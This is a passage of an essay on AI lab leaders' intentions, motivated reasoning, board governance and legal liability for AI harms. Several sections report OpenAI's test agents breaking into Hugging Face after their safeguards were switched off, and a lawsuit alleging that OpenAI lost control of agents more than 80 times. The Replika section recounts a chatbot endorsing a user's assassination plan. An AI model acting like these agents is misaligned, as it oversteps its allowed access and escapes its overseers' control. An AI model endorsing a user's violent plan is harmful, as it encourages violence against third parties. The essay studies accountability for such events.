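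He found this incentive in himself too. He had been proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling to think it might have made the world worse. He had once called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind", according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), but didn't see then how its distrust might turn important allies into enemies. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that after leaving, he talked to hundreds of people elsewhere in the industry and in the media, and came to regard his earlier view of Altman as "far too cynical".

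In the letter, Zarkesh also praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work on regulation, its openness about safety and its efforts to warn the public. He counts the access for outside evaluators, the delay to the next training run and the transfer of capabilities researchers to safety work as real sacrifices.

He calls OpenAI's publication of its perplexity figures "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same. He concedes that a limit based on perplexity might suit OpenAI commercially, and that perplexity is only a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But every measure has faults, and he fears that Anthropic will always find reasonable objections to any measure that disadvantages it, and will be unable to tell whether competition is influencing its judgement.

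Zarkesh saw what followed as a missed opportunity. On 30 November Amodei published about 4,000 words on pacing and gave one sentence to OpenAI's figures, welcoming them as a step towards measuring capability. Zarkesh found this dismissive, though he accepts that Amodei may have good reasons to prefer other measures. He makes the same complaint about an essay in which Altman and Greg Brockman proposed their own limits but ignored Anthropic's proposals and recent concessions. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) reports that when he joined Anthropic, he expected it to be the most mature company once AGI arrived. He now thinks that many of Amodei's predictions came true but that Anthropic alienated the companies it needed to unite. He hopes Anthropic will become as generous as it is farsighted, and wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

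Citing Business Insider, Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. Amodei's essay contains a partial answer, although he wasn't replying to Zarkesh. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies that failed to hire them. Those companies then have an incentive to copy the practice even if they dislike Anthropic. This could work for practices that a company can adopt by itself, but an agreement on pacing needs the trust that Zarkesh says is missing.

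Anthropic may also have good grounds for its low opinion of competitors. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). According to a summary of his account in Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»* (2026), many people at OpenAI hadn't yet grasped the scale of the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it much better. But he thinks this understanding trapped Anthropic, because its staff concluded that they had to build superintelligence before somebody less responsible did. Coxon's account therefore supports Zarkesh's description of Anthropic's reasoning but gives less support to Zarkesh's kinder view of OpenAI.

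### How much do money and identity distort judgement?

People's wishes can influence how they weigh evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had students negotiate over a lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same evidence and guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When students knew their side before reading the evidence, those acting for the plaintiff guessed about $18,500 more than those acting for the defendant, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

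The students had little at stake and had belonged to their side for less than an afternoon. Anthropic's researchers read about OpenAI after years of working for a competitor, and many presumably own Anthropic shares. The experiment also suggests that reviewers could reduce the bias by judging a safety report or a proposed limit before they learn which company wrote it, although experts might often guess.

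Intelligence may not protect people from this bias. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Dan Kahan and colleagues asked more than 1,100 Americans to interpret a table of numbers. When the numbers were about gun control, people tended to read them correctly if the right answer suited their politics, and the political gap was widest among those who were best with numbers. Attempts to repeat that last finding have had mixed results, so it would be unwise to conclude that clever people are generally more biased.

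Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI executives, and former employees' accounts are weaker evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned on 9 February 2026, according to The South First. He wrote that he had often seen, in himself and in the organisation, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to VKTR. He didn't say which decisions he meant. Zarkesh could also be biased, since people who leave a company have a motive to believe they were right to leave.

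Even so, his remark about identity is plausible, and it implies that altruists are less safe, contrary to the usual assumption. An altruist who admits that a competitor is just as careful may lose her reason for doing the work, while someone who builds AI only for the money can admit it easily.

### When good aims improve a decision

In the example with five companies, suppose half of the possible releases have a value of +1 and half have a value of −1. If the companies decide separately, 37% of the releases that happen will be harmful, compared with 3% if they follow a majority vote. The companies' aims are equally good in both cases, so good intentions are weak evidence of a good release decision unless something corrects the companies' errors and restrains their competition.

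Independent reviewers can correct errors that developers share, as long as the reviewers don't make the same errors. METR, for instance, has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect its reviews of both companies. Reviewers also need the power to delay a release, because a company racing its competitors can go ahead despite a worrying report. Competitive pressure needs a different remedy, such as a limit that applies to every developer, so that no company falls behind by being careful.

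Defenders of judging leaders by their aims can reply that somebody has to accept these corrections. A leader who only wants to win will resist any rule that slows her down, while one who wants the best outcome has a reason to let others overrule her, because she knows her own estimate may be the most optimistic of the five. This is a good reason to care about leaders' aims, especially while governments leave so much to the companies.

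But it only works if she doubts her own judgement. Zarkesh worries about leaders who want the best outcome and are sure it depends on their company staying ahead, since they could resist a good rule with a clear conscience. Outsiders can learn more by watching whether a leader gives up some of her power to decide. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei has proposed a law that would require 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic couldn't end whenever it liked, as it can with its own waiting period.

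## Who answers for a release, the leaders or the company?

Praising or blaming a leader for a release assumes that the decision was hers. Usually many people contribute to it. Researchers trained the model, testers examined it, sales staff promised it to customers, and directors could have stopped it. The result may not be what any of them wanted, including the chief executive.

### How a board can decide what most directors oppose

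Suppose Tern, the invented company whose model finds flaws in hospital software, has a board of three. Its policy is to release a model if the safeguards will hold and hospitals can install the fixes in time.

| Director | Will the safeguards hold? | Can hospitals keep up? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brandt | Yes | No | No |
| Castillo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

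If the board votes on each condition and then applies its policy, Tern releases the model, even though Brandt and Castillo think it shouldn't. If the directors vote directly on the release, they reject it, but they can't give a reason that most of them accept. If each director independently had a 70% chance of voting yes on each condition, a board of three would face this conflict about 13% of the time.

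The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses a similar case in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. An appellant should get a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced him to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges favour a retrial, but if they vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail and he doesn't get one. In 2002 Pettit and Christian List proved that no voting procedure can guarantee consistent answers if it treats all voters alike, treats all questions alike and allows every consistent set of opinions. A board that wants its decisions to follow from its stated reasons must therefore sometimes do what most of its directors oppose.

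List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat some organisations as agents with views of their own. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions for holding anything responsible: it must be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgements, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control its choices. A crowd in a stampede meets none of these conditions, but a company with a board, a safety framework and the power to stop a release plausibly meets all three.

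List's main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The sinking killed 193 people. Managers had refused captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but a manslaughter case collapsed because prosecutors couldn't attribute enough of the fault to any one senior person. Britain changed its law in 2007, so courts can now convict a company of manslaughter for gross failures in how its senior managers run it.

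List thinks that holding the company responsible can close such gaps, but he warns against assuming that every gap needs closing, because sometimes a disaster is nobody's fault.

A sceptic could reply that individuals still steer the board. If Brandt sees where the votes are heading, she can block the release by saying that the safeguards will fail, even though she believes they'll hold. An account that attributes the decision only to Tern would leave out her part in it.

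### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the difficulty of blaming anyone for a decision that many people contributed to "the problem of many hands". He thought the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole, distort responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's actions or failures to act helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely.

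At Tern, a tester may have left a worrying result out of his summary, a sales manager may have promised customers a launch date, and the chief executive, Marta Quill, may have signed off on the release without reading anything. Each of them can blame the others, but one person's fault doesn't reduce another's. If Quill signed without reading anything, the tester's omission doesn't make her any less careless.

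Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. They count an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of acts that would have been enough to produce the result. Suppose all three of Tern's directors vote for a harmful release and two votes are enough. Each can truthfully say the release would have gone ahead without her vote. But each vote, paired with one other, was enough to carry the decision. Each director therefore helped cause the release, and each could have voted no.

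Even more people shape an AI model than a board decision. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) traces a model's judgement to the people who produced its data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set its safeguard thresholds. He objects to saying that a model "went rogue" because this reports "a gap in human judgment as an act of the machine". He would hold people and institutions accountable based on what they knew, what authority they had and whether they could intervene. By that standard, Sam Altman bears a great deal of responsibility, while a contractor paid hourly to rank answers bears very little.

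### Who can overrule the leaders?

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board belonged to the nonprofit that then controlled all of OpenAI, and its directors owed a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors could hardly answer for that release, because they lacked the information that List's second condition requires.

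Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

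OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the decision last, perhaps partly because they explained so little. Staff who own valuable shares and don't know why their chief executive has gone are unlikely to side with the board. Directors who stopped a particular release and published a frightening test result might get more support.

OpenAI has since given a safety committee the power to halt releases, as part of its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Paul Christiano's seat on that committee therefore carries authority, at least on paper.

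Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to deal with the same problem. Under the design it published in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing number of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees influence releases indirectly, by choosing directors who can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic also included what it called a failsafe, under which a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. This protects the company from foolish trustees, but it could also let shareholders remove a check on Anthropic just when it started costing them money.

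Leaders elsewhere have very different degrees of control. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so nobody there can overrule him. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, though the Chinese government could presumably overrule him. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but answers to Sundar Pichai, and DeepMind negotiated for years for more independence from Google until the talks failed in 2021. Hassabis could therefore fairly say that a release he opposed was Google's decision, while Zuckerberg couldn't say the same about Meta.

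### Leaving and staying

Employees also share responsibility for what their company builds. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh relates Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 to the choice the economist Albert Hirschman described between "exit" and "voice". Staff who think their institution is going wrong can leave, which frees them to speak, or stay and use their access to change it.

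Hirschman worried that the people who care most about an institution's quality often leave first, depriving it of the criticism it most needs. Evan Hubinger instead stayed at Anthropic and published his own alarming estimate of the risk. Umoh adds that the longer someone works on something he later calls dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from a wish for absolution. Coxon is still partly responsible for the models he helped train before resigning. But he was one researcher among many and couldn't have stopped a release, so he bears much less responsibility than his chief executives.

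Employees' objections also carry more weight when they threaten to leave. OpenAI's staff got Altman back as CEO by threatening to quit together, and they could make the same threat over a release they thought unsafe.

### How criminal law grades a state of mind

American criminal law describes fault more precisely than most public argument about AI does. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, distinguishes four grades of fault. The examples in the table involve attacks on hospitals and Otto Lind, an invented security salesman who profits from them.

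| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants the result | Lind publishes a hacking model so that criminals will attack hospitals |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain of it | An executive sells access to a man who has told her which hospital he will attack |
| Recklessness | She consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Quill reads that testers broke the safeguards in an hour, and releases anyway |
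| Negligence | She should have noticed such a risk but didn't | Quill signs without opening the report |

For many crimes, including murder, the law treats knowingly causing harm as seriously as causing it on purpose. The distinction between intended and foreseen harm therefore protects an executive less than the doctrine of double effect might suggest. But she isn't guilty of fraud just because she is sure that some unknown customer will commit it. A builder of skyscrapers may be almost certain that a worker will eventually get hurt, but prosecutors don't charge him with assault when it happens.

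To convict someone as an accessory to another person's crime, prosecutors usually have to show that they intended to encourage it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021, meaning to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had told his plan to a companion on the chatbot app Replika, which replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a human who had said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But the law does not recognise a chatbot as having intentions, and Replika's makers presumably did not want the Queen killed. Krook would fill such gaps partly with strict liability offences, which require no guilty mind, for developers whose systems cause public harm.

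There is a precedent for punishing leaders for violations they didn't intend. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over a rat infestation in one of its warehouses. Park had told subordinates to deal with the rats, but he was still liable because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250. This doctrine mostly covers food and drugs, and courts would probably be reluctant to impose long prison sentences under it.

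A company has no mind of its own, so courts need a rule for deciding what it knew or intended. American federal courts generally attribute to a company what its employees do and know in the course of their work. English courts traditionally looked for a guilty person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind", which is why the ferry case failed. Australia's federal criminal code also lets prosecutors rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. The legal scholar Elise Bant goes further, arguing that a company's systems and policies are its state of mind. If a developer's release process always ends in approval, then on Bant's view the company intends to release whatever the testers find, even if every executive sincerely believes in caution.

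### Reasonable care and defective products

In most civil cases, a person who has suffered harm doesn't have to prove that the defendant had a guilty mind. In an English case from 1837, Menlove had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent man. Under that standard, an AI leader couldn't defend herself just by showing that she sincerely thought her safeguards were good enough.

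The American judge Learned Hand put the standard into a formula in 1947. A person is negligent if she skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

*cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm*

Suppose another month of testing would cost Tern $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million attack from 5% to 1%. The testing would prevent $4 million in expected harm, so Tern would be negligent to skip it, however much Quill cares about patients. In 1932, Hand had also ruled that tugboat owners were liable for lost barges because their tugs had no working radios to pick up storm warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. A whole industry can be careless, so an AI company can't excuse weak safeguards just by showing that its competitors' are no better.

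Under strict product liability, neither good intentions nor reasonable care is a defence. Someone hurt by an exploding bottle needs to show that the bottle was defective. For design defects, however, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings back much of the negligence test.

American courts have begun applying these rules to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In 2025 the judge let product liability claims proceed and kept Google in the case because it had allegedly supplied technology while knowing the risks. The mother also sued Character's two founders, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The Raine family sued OpenAI and Altman personally in 2025 over their son's death, alleging that Altman had rushed GPT-4o's release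 ahead of a Google launch. OpenAI denies causing the death. An officer isn't liable just for running the company, but she can be if she personally authorised or took part in the wrongful act.

In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that developers put on the market from 9 December 2026. The rules exempt free and open-source software only if it is supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that publishes model weights as part of its business may still be liable.

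### Does responsibility follow intention?

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that all these legal routes rest on one principle, that responsibility follows intention. People choose what an AI system will optimise for, select its training data, and decide who can use it and with what safeguards, and the user gives it instructions. Hilbert would have courts trace these choices, grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was, and divide the liability accordingly.

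He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose maker sets the odds but not the result of any one roll. Nobody chose for OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, but people made the attack likely by switching off the agents' safeguards and then telling them to score well on a test.

This approach helps identify the right people, but the argument doesn't fully support the title. Hilbert accepts that hardly anyone intends the harmful output. On his account, liability depends mostly on what people "knew or should have known" about the risks, which amounts to recklessness or negligence. A well-meaning developer and a cynical one would therefore be almost equally liable if they made the same choices with the same information.

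Hilbert also says that the chain of human choices is never broken, even when one AI system trains another. But the chain does get longer. If Claude leads a quarter of the development tasks at Anthropic, some choices that shape the next Claude are ones no employee made or perhaps even noticed. Anthropic would still answer for them, because it set up the process, but it would be harder to say which employee should.

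### California, Musk and the Federal Trade Commission

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation, its public benefit corporation and up to 100 defendants not yet named. Altman is not among the named defendants. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He doesn't allege that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack to happen.

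Bonta bases his case on the company's culture and procedures, much as Bant would. He alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps him show that it knew the danger. Frank warnings can therefore hurt a company's defense in court. A company that had kept quiet could still be liable for what it should have known, but the state would have more to prove.

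*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. That may be a fair objection to Bonta's choice of target, but the tugboat owners in Hand's case could have made much the same objection. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has yet tested either side's account.

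The trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI ended without a ruling on whether the company's founding purpose bound its leaders. Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave OpenAI $38 million, and he wanted both men removed and up to $150 billion paid to its nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given the money without conditions. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). Musk's lawyer promised an appeal, though Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought it might be difficult to win.

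In consumer protection law, a leader's state of mind matters more to her own liability than to her company's. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of this law. CBS News reported in October that the Commission had subpoenaed both companies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the company believed the claim. To make an executive pay personally, it generally has to show that she controlled or took part in the deception, and that she knew about it or was recklessly indifferent to the truth.

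### Duties that begin with computing power

Legislators have also imposed duties on developers that apply before anyone gets hurt. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state.

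These thresholds are the closest that lawmakers have come to judging developers by capability alone. A careful company and a careless one cross them at the same point. But computing power is only a stand-in for capability. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word-piece × word-pieces of training text*

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion word-pieces. That works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion word-pieces, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 rivalled OpenAI's best released model of the time at mathematics. The European Commission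 can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it.

Intentions matter again when officials consider penalties. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models only for intentional or negligent breaches. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. So in law, a leader's honesty matters more for judging what she says about a model than for deciding which duties apply to it.

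Singhal has a different objection to laws like SB 53. Engineers usually define safety as freedom from risks that society won't tolerate, but these laws let each developer decide which risks are tolerable, because it writes the framework it must follow. He is right that developers set the standard, but a company that breaks its published framework now risks a penalty, while breaking a voluntary promise risked only criticism. California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size.

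### Why a legal verdict can differ from a moral one

A court can order Tern to pay a hospital without judging Quill to be a bad person. Somebody must bear the hospital's loss. Because Tern made money from the product and is better able to insure against the damage, there is good reason to hold it liable even without blame.

The law is sometimes more lenient than morality, for good reasons. Musk's suit failed on a time limit, which exists because memories fade and people need to settle their affairs. Altman's critics can still ask whether he honored his commitments to the people who funded a charity. Luck also matters more in court, since a company that takes a terrible risk and harms nobody usually owes no damages. And a court needs evidence that meets its rules, while someone deciding whether to work for Altman can reasonably act on a pattern of stories that would never convince a jury.

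Punishing a company also affects people who did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the worry that blaming a group is unjust to members who didn't directly cause the harm. A heavy fine on OpenAI would cost its shareholders money, including employees who had objected to the testing. That may be acceptable as a way to make the company more careful, but it doesn't show that each of them deserves the loss.

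Lawsuits also come too late for the worst harms, and a bankrupt developer can't compensate anyone. Hilbert suggests borrowing from nuclear power, where operators pay into a common fund for accidents. Such a fund could cover a blackout or a wave of attacks on hospitals. No fund could cover a catastrophe on the scale some AI leaders describe, so for those risks, duties that apply before a release matter far more than damages paid afterwards. This is true even if legislators have to trigger those duties with a measure as crude as a count of arithmetic operations.
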